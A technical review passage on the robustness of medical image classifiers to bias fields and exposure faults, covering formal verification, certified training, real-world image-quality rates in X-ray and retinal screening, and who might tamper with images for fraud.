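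The 16 coefficients a are the only unknowns. Because the image is fixed, each new pixel value is a weighted sum of the coefficients, which a neural network layer can compute. The method puts this layer in front of the original network, so the verifier searches over 16 input values instead of thousands of pixels.

Consider an image with three pixels in a row, with values 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, and a field with only a constant a₀ and a slope a₁. The brightness factors are a₀ + a₁/3, a₀ + 2a₁/3 and a₀ + a₁, so the new layer computes

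$$\begin{pmatrix}x'_1\\x'_2\\x'_3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0.1\\0.6&0.4\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}a_0\\a_1\end{pmatrix}$$

Setting a₀ = 1 and a₁ = 0 returns the original image. Suppose the network subtracts the two outer pixels from twice the middle one and reports a lesion if the result is positive. The original score is 0.4, and with the field it becomes 0.4a₀ + 0.2a₁. If a₀ ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and a₁ from −0.2 to 0.2, the lowest possible score is 0.32 − 0.04 = 0.28. This is positive, so none of the infinitely many fields in the set can change the answer.

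Real networks are harder to verify because most of their units use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. If a unit's input could be either positive or negative, the verifier can enclose the function between straight lines, but this loosens the bounds. When the bounds are too loose for a proof, the verifier can split the set of fields into smaller sets and try each one. This is practical with 16 inputs but rarely with thousands, so having few settings weakens a smooth attack and also makes it easier to prove that the attack cannot succeed.

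VeriNetBF, the 2021 team's tool, can analyse networks with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLU units, and the team applied it to networks trained on everyday photographs and on MRI scans. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest for verification tools that included the encoding as a benchmark. This benchmark used a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight convolutional layers and gave each tool five minutes per image. The benchmark had 16 inputs, while the contest's noise benchmarks on similar photographs had about 3,100 or more.

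The encoding turns the pixel values into weights of the new layer, so every image needs its own version of the network. The image must also stay fixed, because a product of two unknowns is not linear. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) had the same problem with contrast changes, which also multiply the image, and could not combine them with noise in one proof. A real scan has both shading and noise, and a proof about shading alone does not cover the combination.

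### Why simple bounds lose the smoothness

Interval bound propagation is the method that bounds a network's output with the least computation. It records the lowest and highest value that each unit can take and uses them to compute the next layer's limits. In the three-pixel example, the limits are 0.22 to 0.38, 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.7. They give a lowest score of 2 × 0.4 − 0.38 − 0.7 = −0.28, so the proof fails, although the true minimum is +0.28. A score of −0.28 would require a single field to darken the middle pixel by a third while brightening its neighbours by 27% and 40%, which is impossible for a field with a straight slope.

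Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023) prove in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations* that the interval method gives the same bounds for a uniform brightness shift as for independent noise on each pixel. If the same unknown amount, at most λ in size, is added to every pixel, the method records that each pixel may rise or fall by up to λ, but not that all pixels move together. Every later layer starts from these limits, which are the same as those for noise with a budget of λ. An interval proof of robustness to the shift is therefore as hard to obtain as one for noise that varies independently across thousands of pixels.

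Symbolic interval propagation avoids much of this by writing each bound as a formula in the original unknowns. If two pixels have values of 120 and 100 and both shift by the same amount, the shift cancels and the difference stays at 20. Separate intervals for a shift of up to 10 in either direction would allow any difference from 0 to 40.

The symbolic method has to track every input, so it takes a lot of computation for noise. By Henriksen and Lomuscio's formula, one training step for a four-class classifier takes about as much computation as 39 ordinary passes through the network when there are 16 inputs. With a separate input for each pixel of a 128 × 128 image, it would take as much as nearly 33,000 passes.

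Some current software still represents a bias field as separate limits on each pixel. VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a guide to the verification tool NNV, does this for MRI. Such a proof is valid and also covers noise within the same limits, but a failed proof is weak evidence that the classifier is vulnerable to smooth fields. The VeriS method, from *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, preserves how pixels change together by adding a small network in front of the original, much as Henriksen and colleagues do.

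### Certified training on brain scans

Henriksen and Lomuscio also used these bounds in training. Their certified training adds a penalty based on an upper limit for the error under any field in the set, whereas adversarial augmentation trains on one harmful field at a time. They compared two ways of computing this limit. RSIP-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and symbolic bounds for the output, while RSIP-SSIP uses symbolic bounds throughout.

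The data were 7,023 MRI slices, which the network had to sort into four tumour classes. An ordinary network was 97.8% accurate. In the table, ε sets the size of the fields, and each certified network was trained for the size in its row. All figures are percentages of the test images.

| ε | Ordinary network, certified | Interval training, accuracy | Interval training, certified | Symbolic training, accuracy | Symbolic training, certified |
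|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 97.5 |
| 5 | 89.2 | 97.1 | 95.6 | 97.9 | 96.6 |
| 10 | 17.4 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 97.9 | 96.1 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 95.3 | 71.2 | 98.0 | 94.0 |
| 40 | 0.0 | 87.4 | 44.3 | 97.4 | 96.6 |

At the largest size, symbolic training certified 96.6% of the images and reduced accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 40, it reduced accuracy more, from 82.9% to 76.6%, and certified 62.9% of images, while interval training reduced accuracy to 46.3%. Brain slices may be an easier case because they look much more alike than everyday photographs.

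The certified share is higher at ε = 40 than at ε = 20, but each figure comes from a different network. Every field allowed at ε = 20 is also allowed at ε = 40, so the network trained for ε = 40 is also robust on at least 96.6% of the images at ε = 20. Differences of two or three points between rows may therefore reflect chance in training more than the size of the field.

The 0.0% for the ordinary network means that the bounds were too loose to prove any scan safe, not that bias fields fooled the network on every scan. The true share of robust scans lies between 0% and 97.8%. Certified training narrows this range by making the network both more stable and easier to bound, but the certified figures do not separate the two effects. Henriksen and Lomuscio report no attack on the ordinary network. A gradient search over the bias field's 16 coefficients would take little compute, and each scan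 on which it fooled the network would lower the upper end of the range.

### How large the certified fields are

The paper does not give the unit of ε. It states that the constant coefficient may lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and each of the other 15 between −ε/15 and ε/15. If ε were used without a unit, ε = 1 would allow a constant of zero, which turns every scan black. The network would then have to assign every scan to the same class, so it could not be certified on 97.7% of a test set with four classes. The ε values from 1 to 40 must therefore be multiples of a smaller unit.

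The certificates' usefulness for MRI depends on the unit of ε. The powers in the polynomial lie between 0 and 1, so the 15 varying terms can change the brightness factor by at most ε between two places. At ε = 40, this allows a difference of 4% of the original brightness if the unit is a thousandth, about 16% if it is 1/255, and 40% if it is a hundredth. The strongest certificate could therefore cover none, part or all of the usual 10% to 20% variation in MRI.

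The competition benchmark used ε = 0.06, which it took from the 2021 paper. This confirms that ε is a fraction there, but the unit could still be any of the three. The best guess is 1/255, because verification studies often measure changes in grey levels. If that is right, the certificates would cover moderate shading but not the strongest fields seen in ordinary scans.

### Attacks and networks beyond these proofs

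None of these certificates covers AdvSBF. The encoding requires each altered pixel to be a weighted sum of the attacker's settings, which is not the case for AdvSBF because it works on the logarithm of the field and also warps the coordinates. A verifier could still cover polynomials of the same degree applied directly to the brightness, but it would need 66 inputs instead of 16.

BEF fits the encoding better. For a fixed photograph, each fused pixel is a linear function of the blending weights, apart from clipping, so an extra layer could represent the attack exactly. But BEF's pyramid has more blending weights than the photograph has pixels, so searching over the weights instead of the pixels would not make verification easier.

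Networks that outline organs are harder to verify than classifiers, because they give an answer for every pixel. According to *NNV3* (2026), exact verification fails on high-dimensional segmentation. For large networks that segment lung X-rays, the new version of NNV it presents instead offers probabilistic guarantees, which leave some chance of error. Stuart (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation*, bounds the output of networks for three-dimensional scans, but the calculations are manageable only with graphics processors.

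### Whether brightness shifts are worse than noise

In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam (2026) compared noise with uniform brightness shifts on chest X-rays and skin photographs, all reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. For each kind of image, they trained a fully connected network and a small convolutional one. They ran two verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, on 20 correctly classified images per setting, for a total of 640 runs.

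One study concludes that brightness shifts expose more severe failures than noise and that robustness to them is harder to verify. For the convolutional X-ray network, it found 23 counterexamples under brightness shifts and only one under noise.

This conclusion conflicts with a simple argument. A brightness shift of size b changes every pixel by at most b, so a noise budget of b also allows it. Any shift that fools the network is therefore a counterexample for noise of the same size, which means that brightness cannot fool a network on more images than noise can at equal size. Elboher and colleagues used the same kind of reasoning to skip nearly 60% of their verification runs, since a counterexample at one strength also counts at every greater strength.

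DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam used unequal sizes. The next table gives the number of counterexamples in 40 runs, with undecided runs in brackets and sizes in grey levels.

| Network | Noise 1 | Noise 3 | Noise 5 | Brightness 5 | Brightness 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, fully connected | 0 (0) | 6 (0) | – | 6 (0) | 10 (0) |
| X-ray, convolutional | 0 (0) | 1 (1) | – | 4 (5) | 19 (15) |
| Skin, fully connected | – | 2 (0) | 6 (0) | 7 (0) | 13 (1) |
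| Skin, convolutional | – | 10 (10) | 14 (22) | 21 (11) | 26 (14) |

The 23 to 1 contrast is between brightness shifts of 5 and 10 grey levels and noise of 1 and 3 grey levels. Noise of 10 grey levels would have fooled the X-ray network on at least as many images as the brightness shift of 10 did, whether or not the verifiers found the counterexamples.

Only the skin networks allow a comparison at the same size, 5 grey levels. For the convolutional one, the verifiers found counterexamples in 21 runs under brightness and 14 under noise, proved robustness in eight and four, and left 11 and 22 undecided. The failures they missed under noise must be among those 22 undecided runs. Brightness was therefore easier to verify for this network, as we would expect, since it has one unknown and noise has thousands.

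The fully connected skin network has seven counterexamples under brightness and six under noise, with no undecided runs. This is impossible if both tests used the same images. Even if they used different images, the count of seven is suspect. Within each test, both verifiers ran on the same images and agreed whenever both reached a decision, so with no undecided runs the count should be even. The totals are also inconsistent, since the text gives 145 counterexamples but the comparison of the two verifiers adds up to 160. These discrepancies are too small to change the broad pattern, but a difference of one counterexample is not meaningful.

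In the study, a uniform brightness shift of no more than 4% of the intensity range was enough to change at least half of the convolutional X-ray network's correct answers. Two verifiers found 19 counterexamples between them, which must involve at least 10 of the 20 images. The network had been trained with random changes in brightness and contrast with a stated magnitude of 0.04, so this light augmentation did not prevent the failures.

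A network may also be vulnerable when a verifier leaves a run undecided. Marabou left 71 runs undecided within its 120-second limit. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 62 of them and proved robustness in six. Many of the brain scans that Henriksen and Lomuscio could not certify for the ordinary network may likewise be vulnerable, although their method is limited by loose bounds rather than time.

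Elboher and colleagues made a fairer comparison in their study of an Airbus runway classifier, testing noise and brightness at some of the same sizes. They ran Marabou on 1,145 correctly classified images and found the network considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness changes. The subset argument guarantees the direction of this result, but not the size of the difference.

A network's resistance to noise is a poor guide to its resistance to smooth changes. On one traffic sign in Paterson and colleagues' study, the smallest harmful noise was 0.002 of the intensity range for one network and 0.006 for another, so the second was more robust to noise. But the first withstood haze up to a level of 0.62, and the second only up to 0.53. A hospital choosing between two networks by their noise certificates could therefore pick the one that is less robust to uneven brightness.

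### Networks that ignore overall brightness

For one kind of brightness change, the design of the network can guarantee robustness without a verifier. Most layers multiply their inputs by weights and then add constants called bias terms, which have nothing to do with bias fields. Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, remove these constants. If every pixel doubles, every weighted sum in the first layer doubles too. ReLU and pooling preserve the doubling, so it passes through all the layers and finally doubles every class score. The highest score stays the highest. The proof holds for any positive factor s:

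$$f(sx)=s\,f(x)$$

where f gives the class scores.

Geng and colleagues tested this on images darkened to as little as 0.0001 of their original brightness. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet50 scored 75.4% on normal images, 66.7% at a quarter of the brightness and 47.3% at a tenth. The version without bias terms scored 73.8% at every level. On normal images, the guarantee reduced accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points.

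The tests only darkened the images. Brightening can push pixels past white, and clipping them breaks the proportionality. Very dark recorded images also lose detail when a camera rounds their values to whole grey levels, and no network can restore that detail. Batch normalization is another obstacle because it subtracts a stored average inside the network, which reintroduces a constant offset. The standard versions of ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121, the designs that Tian's team attacked, all use it. Geng and colleagues had to replace it in their larger networks.

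The guarantee does not extend to a field that varies across the image, because no single factor s describes the change. Suppose a unit subtracts a pixel of value 0.4 from one of value 0.5. Halving both pixels changes the result from 0.1 to 0.05, which is still positive. A field that multiplies the brighter pixel by 0.7 and leaves the other unchanged gives 0.35 − 0.4 = −0.05, which ReLU turns into zero.

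A smooth field multiplies neighbouring pixels by almost the same factor, so the first layers of a convolutional network would respond almost as they do to uniform scaling. The field matters more in later layers, which combine distant parts of the image. If it makes the left lung 20% brighter than the right, the features from the left lung count for roughly 20% more when the network compares the two, and the diagnosis can change.

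Removing the network's bias terms could still simplify a proof. Without them, multiplying all 16 coefficients of a field by the same positive number would not change the network's answer, as long as no pixel is clipped. The verifier could therefore fix the constant coefficient at 1 and search only the other 15, with slightly wider limits.

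## Exposure and shading faults in clinical use

How accidental shading and bad exposure affect patients depends on how large the faults are, how often they occur and what clinics do with the faulty images.

### How large and how common natural faults are

Some shading is normal in MRI, where Gaillochet and colleagues put the usual variation at 10% to 20%. One of their experiments suggests that networks can tolerate unfamiliar shading of this size. They trained a network on images with ordinary shading to reconstruct brain images from incomplete scans. They then tested it on 20 people's scans, both with the original bias fields and with the fields inverted, so that areas that had been too bright became too dark. With a fifth of the usual measurements, the average error was 5.72% with the original fields and 5.58% with the inverted ones. But this is a mild test, because the network worked on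 patches only 28 pixels wide, and a slowly varying field barely changes across that distance. A classifier that compares one side of an image with the other could be more sensitive.

Rates of badly exposed X-rays vary widely between clinics. In *Technical Quality and Diagnostic Impact of Chest X-rays in Tuberculosis Screening* (Ajlan, 2024), a radiologist checked 50 images from each of five Saudi clinics. An image counted as overexposed only if part of the lung stayed dark after the radiologist adjusted the contrast. Overall, 26% were overexposed, but the rate was zero at two clinics and 78% at another. That clinic also produced all 34 images the radiologist considered useless for diagnosis. All but one of the 34 had several faults, so overexposure alone rarely made an image useless.

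Hospitals that count discarded images get much lower figures. *Digital radiography reject analysis* (Bantas, Sweeney and Mdletshe, 2023) examined 76,325 X-rays of all body parts from two New Zealand departments. Staff rejected 7.86% of the images at one and 5.91% at the other, mostly because the patient was badly positioned. Wrong exposure accounted for only 5.0% and 4.1% of the rejects, or about 3.9 and 2.5 of every thousand images taken. These figures leave out bad exposures that staff accepted, and software can often correct an overexposed image. The share of rejects caused by exposure also varies between hospitals. *Suboptimal Chest Radiography and Artificial Intelligence* (Dasegowda, Kalra and colleagues, 2023) reviews one study in which it was 10% and a Nigerian one in which it was 60%.

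All these X-ray studies counted images that were too dark or too bright, not images with uneven brightness, so they give no rate for the kind of shading that AdvSBF imitates.

For retinal photographs, the reported rate of lighting faults depends mostly on how bad the lighting must be to count. In *BRSET*, a Brazilian collection, graders found inadequate lighting in 0.5% of images, inadequate focus in 3.3% and an inadequate field of view in 8.6%. Brant, Nakayama and colleagues (2024), in *Image quality comparison of AirDoc portable retina camera versus eyer*, counted any visible lighting fault in photographs from two handheld cameras, and found one in 75.2% of images from the Eyer and 40.7% from the AirDoc. These percentages match 94 of the 125 Eyer photographs and 44 of the 108 AirDoc photographs that were good enough to grade, so the faults were probably in photographs that specialists could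 still read. The Eyer had more lighting faults, but only 3.1% of its photographs were unusable, compared with 16.3% for the AirDoc.

Cheng's team took its photographs from the Kaggle collection. According to *Reproduction study using public data* (2019), only about 75% of that collection is estimated to be gradable, and some images are over- or underexposed. The networks that Cheng's team attacked were therefore probably trained on some badly exposed images, but this did not protect them from the attack.

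### What happens in screening clinics

Google's trial of retinal screening software in Thailand is the best-known example of image quality causing trouble in practice. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. They found that clinics with limited resources struggled to provide the image quality the software required. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease.

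Later deployments had similar problems. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a sample from a Google system that had screened more than 600,000 people. The system rejected more photographs than human graders did, partly because its developers had set a strict threshold to keep the remaining diagnoses accurate. In Germany, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, tested a program called IDx-DR on photographs taken without eye drops to widen the pupils. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes the opposite fault in another Indian programme, where the software accepted almost every photograph.

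| Deployment | No usable image, according to software | No usable image, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Google system, India | 20.9% of 4,537 patients | 13.1% |
| IDx-DR, Germany | 33.3% of 1,716 patients | 29.1% |
| Public clinic, India | 0.6% of 686 eyes | 7.3% |

The German figures include patients with missing photographs. IDx-DR rejected 25.5% of all patients for image quality alone.

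A program that rejects images more strictly can miss fewer severe cases but send more people for examination. Among the German patients whose images it could analyse, IDx-DR detected 90.2% of those with more than mild retinopathy. If patients without a result count as missed, the figure falls to 52.7%. In practice, a clinic would refer patients without a result to an ophthalmologist. Under that rule, IDx-DR would have missed two severe cases and sent 900 people for examination. RetCAD, a more lenient program, would have missed 13 severe cases and sent 369 people.

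These studies do not show how many rejections were due to lighting. The Google system rejected 32.5% of patients over 60 and 14.9% of younger ones. Brant and colleagues could not measure the causes of rejection, but they suspect clouding inside the eye and pupils that did not open fully. In the lenient Indian programme, 21 of the 50 eyes that people considered ungradable had cataracts, which better lighting would not have corrected.

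Retaking the photograph often helps. *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum* (2021) describes software that checked each photograph immediately and prompted a retake if the quality was poor. The software flagged 28.7% of the first photographs of people over 65, and 71.6% of the second attempts were adequate. Replacing the bad photographs raised the share of mild cases detected from 78.5% to 87.6%. Staff still need training. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Dobson, Jin and Whittaker, 2026) reports that community health workers needed several weeks of on-site support before they could confidently take photographs that the software would accept.

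Quality checks may also stop some attacks. The networks in the two attack studies had to diagnose every image, but a deployed system may reject badly exposed ones. It might reject CBEF's overexposed photographs, though BEF's milder changes would be more likely to pass. An attacker could include the quality check in the search, but would then have to fool both the check and the classifier.

### Random faults in benchmarks

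Benchmarks measure how well networks handle faults that no attacker has chosen. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) presents MediMeta-C, which applies seven kinds of fault at five strengths to X-rays, retinal photographs and three other kinds of medical image. The faults include changes in brightness and contrast, but no bias field. The benchmark tests vision-language models, which learn to match images with written descriptions and can diagnose an image by choosing the description that fits it best.

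The main results are error rates relative to CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on everyday images. A score of 100 means a model makes as many errors as CLIP under the same fault, so its score can stay steady while both models get worse. Scores can also look steady because a model had little accuracy to lose. On blood cells, for example, CLIP was right about 18% of the time on clean images and 19% after brightness changes.

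The model that Imam and colleagues built themselves, RobustMedCLIP, gives a more useful comparison. They took an existing medical model and tuned it on a tenth of the clean training images. Multiplying its relative errors by CLIP's actual error rates gives these approximate accuracies on blood cells, averaged over the five strengths:

| Condition | Accuracy of RobustMedCLIP |
|---|---|
| Clean | 80% |
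| Brightness changed | 68% |
| Contrast changed | 48% |
| Random Gaussian noise | 32% |

Brightness did the least damage of these three faults, but the benchmark does not match their strengths, so the order may only reflect how strong each fault was. Robustness to brightness changes also does not guarantee robustness to contrast changes. On chest X-rays in MedMNIST-C, a related benchmark of small images, MedCLIP made fewer than half as many errors as CLIP when the images were clean or had altered brightness, but 13% more errors than CLIP when they had altered contrast.

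A benchmark for shading would need fields that vary across the image, because a network that handles uniform changes can still fail on uneven ones. The strengths of these fields would need to come from real equipment.

### Average losses and worst-case losses

RobustMedCLIP lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy under random brightness changes, while AdvSBF fooled its target network on more than a third of the X-rays that the network had classified correctly. Comparing the two figures directly is meaningless because the images and networks differ, and because the first figure measures accuracy lost to random changes while the second measures how often a deliberate attack succeeds.

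A clinic can use the average loss in accuracy to predict its errors. If 5% of 10,000 images have a fault that lowers accuracy by 12 points, the clinic can expect about 60 extra errors. An attack's success rate cannot replace the 12 points in this calculation, because ordinary equipment does not produce fields optimized to cause errors. If someone altered 100 images with an attack that succeeds 35% of the time, the attack would cause 35 extra errors, all affecting patients the attacker had chosen.

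Random tests are unsuitable for ruling out attacks. If 1,000 random bias fields all leave an image's diagnosis unchanged, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of such fields would change it. That would reassure a clinic worried about accidental shading, but an attacker needs only one field that changes the diagnosis and can use the classifier's gradient to find it.

A badly adjusted machine affects one patient after another in much the same way, as the 78% overexposure rate at one of Ajlan's five clinics suggests. A network that loses little accuracy on average across all five could still be unreliable at that one, so developers should report results for each site. For each image, they should also report both the average loss and the worst result among, say, 100 random fields of realistic strength. The worst result would show how close ordinary faults come to causing as much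 damage as an attack.

### Who would attack, and where

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues describe the financial motive for such attacks in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019). Doctors in the United States already have an incentive to choose billing codes that pay more, and insurers use software to process claims. If an insurer pays for a treatment only when its program detects disease in an image, a clinic could profit by altering the image. A company could similarly profit by altering scans from its drug trial if a program used them to judge the results.

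Retinal screening allows a much simpler fraud than an adversarial attack. The Indian clinics that use Google's system refer patients whose photographs are ungradable, as well as those with signs of disease. Under such a rule, a clinic that wanted to sell more eye examinations could take bad photographs. It would need an adversarial attack only to obtain a particular diagnosis or hide one.

The main argument against the threat is that an attacker would struggle to get access, because clinical scanners are largely closed systems whose manufacturers control the software. But a closed scanner protects the image only until it leaves the machine. Someone could alter it on its way to the archive, in the archive, or just before the diagnostic program reads it. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues intercepted and altered CT scans on a working hospital's network during an authorized security test.

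Retinal screening is often less closed than a scanner, and each extra transfer or editing step is another point where a file could change. The Thai clinics sent their photographs to a cloud service, and nurses sometimes edited rejected images to get them accepted. Dobson and colleagues describe standalone systems in New Zealand that could not share images, so technical staff had to build workarounds.

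For the fraud that Finlayson and colleagues describe, the closed scanner is hardly an obstacle, because the clinic already has the image file. The clinic is more likely to lack access to the insurer's classifier, and BEF's poor transfer suggests that a surrogate model would be an unreliable substitute. Unlimited resubmission would help the clinic more, since it could try many versions of the image until one worked. Insurers could defend against this with little effort by limiting and recording repeat submissions.

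A dishonest clinic might choose a smooth attack because uneven brightness has an innocent explanation, even though noise is usually stronger and submitting another patient's image requires no machine learning. An auditor might blame the camera for a shaded photograph but would suspect tampering after finding a computed noise pattern. A digital fingerprint made at capture would remove this excuse, because a file altered later would no longer match it.

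The fingerprint would not detect a change made before capture, such as a deliberately misadjusted lamp. But the attacks by Tian's and Cheng's teams alter finished files, and Jin's attack on surgical robots alters recorded camera frames, so none of them produced its shading with the scanner or camera itself. A physical attack would be harder because an operator usually has to set up the equipment before seeing the image, so the same field would have to work on many patients. The controls are also coarse. The vignetting attack with four camera parameters gives a rough idea of how much this would weaken an attack. It fooled its own surrogate on only 9.4% of everyday photographs, even though it chose its settings separately for each one. In X-ray imaging, flat-field correction would remove much of any steady pattern.

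The field studies of retinal screening cannot show whether anyone has tried such an attack, because they measured image quality and accuracy but did not check for tampering. A successful exposure attack would appear in their records as an ordinary wrong diagnosis, and a failed one as a bad photograph. An unusual number of badly exposed images would not be good evidence of fraud either, because the rate at Ajlan's five clinics ranged from zero to 78% with no sign of cheating.
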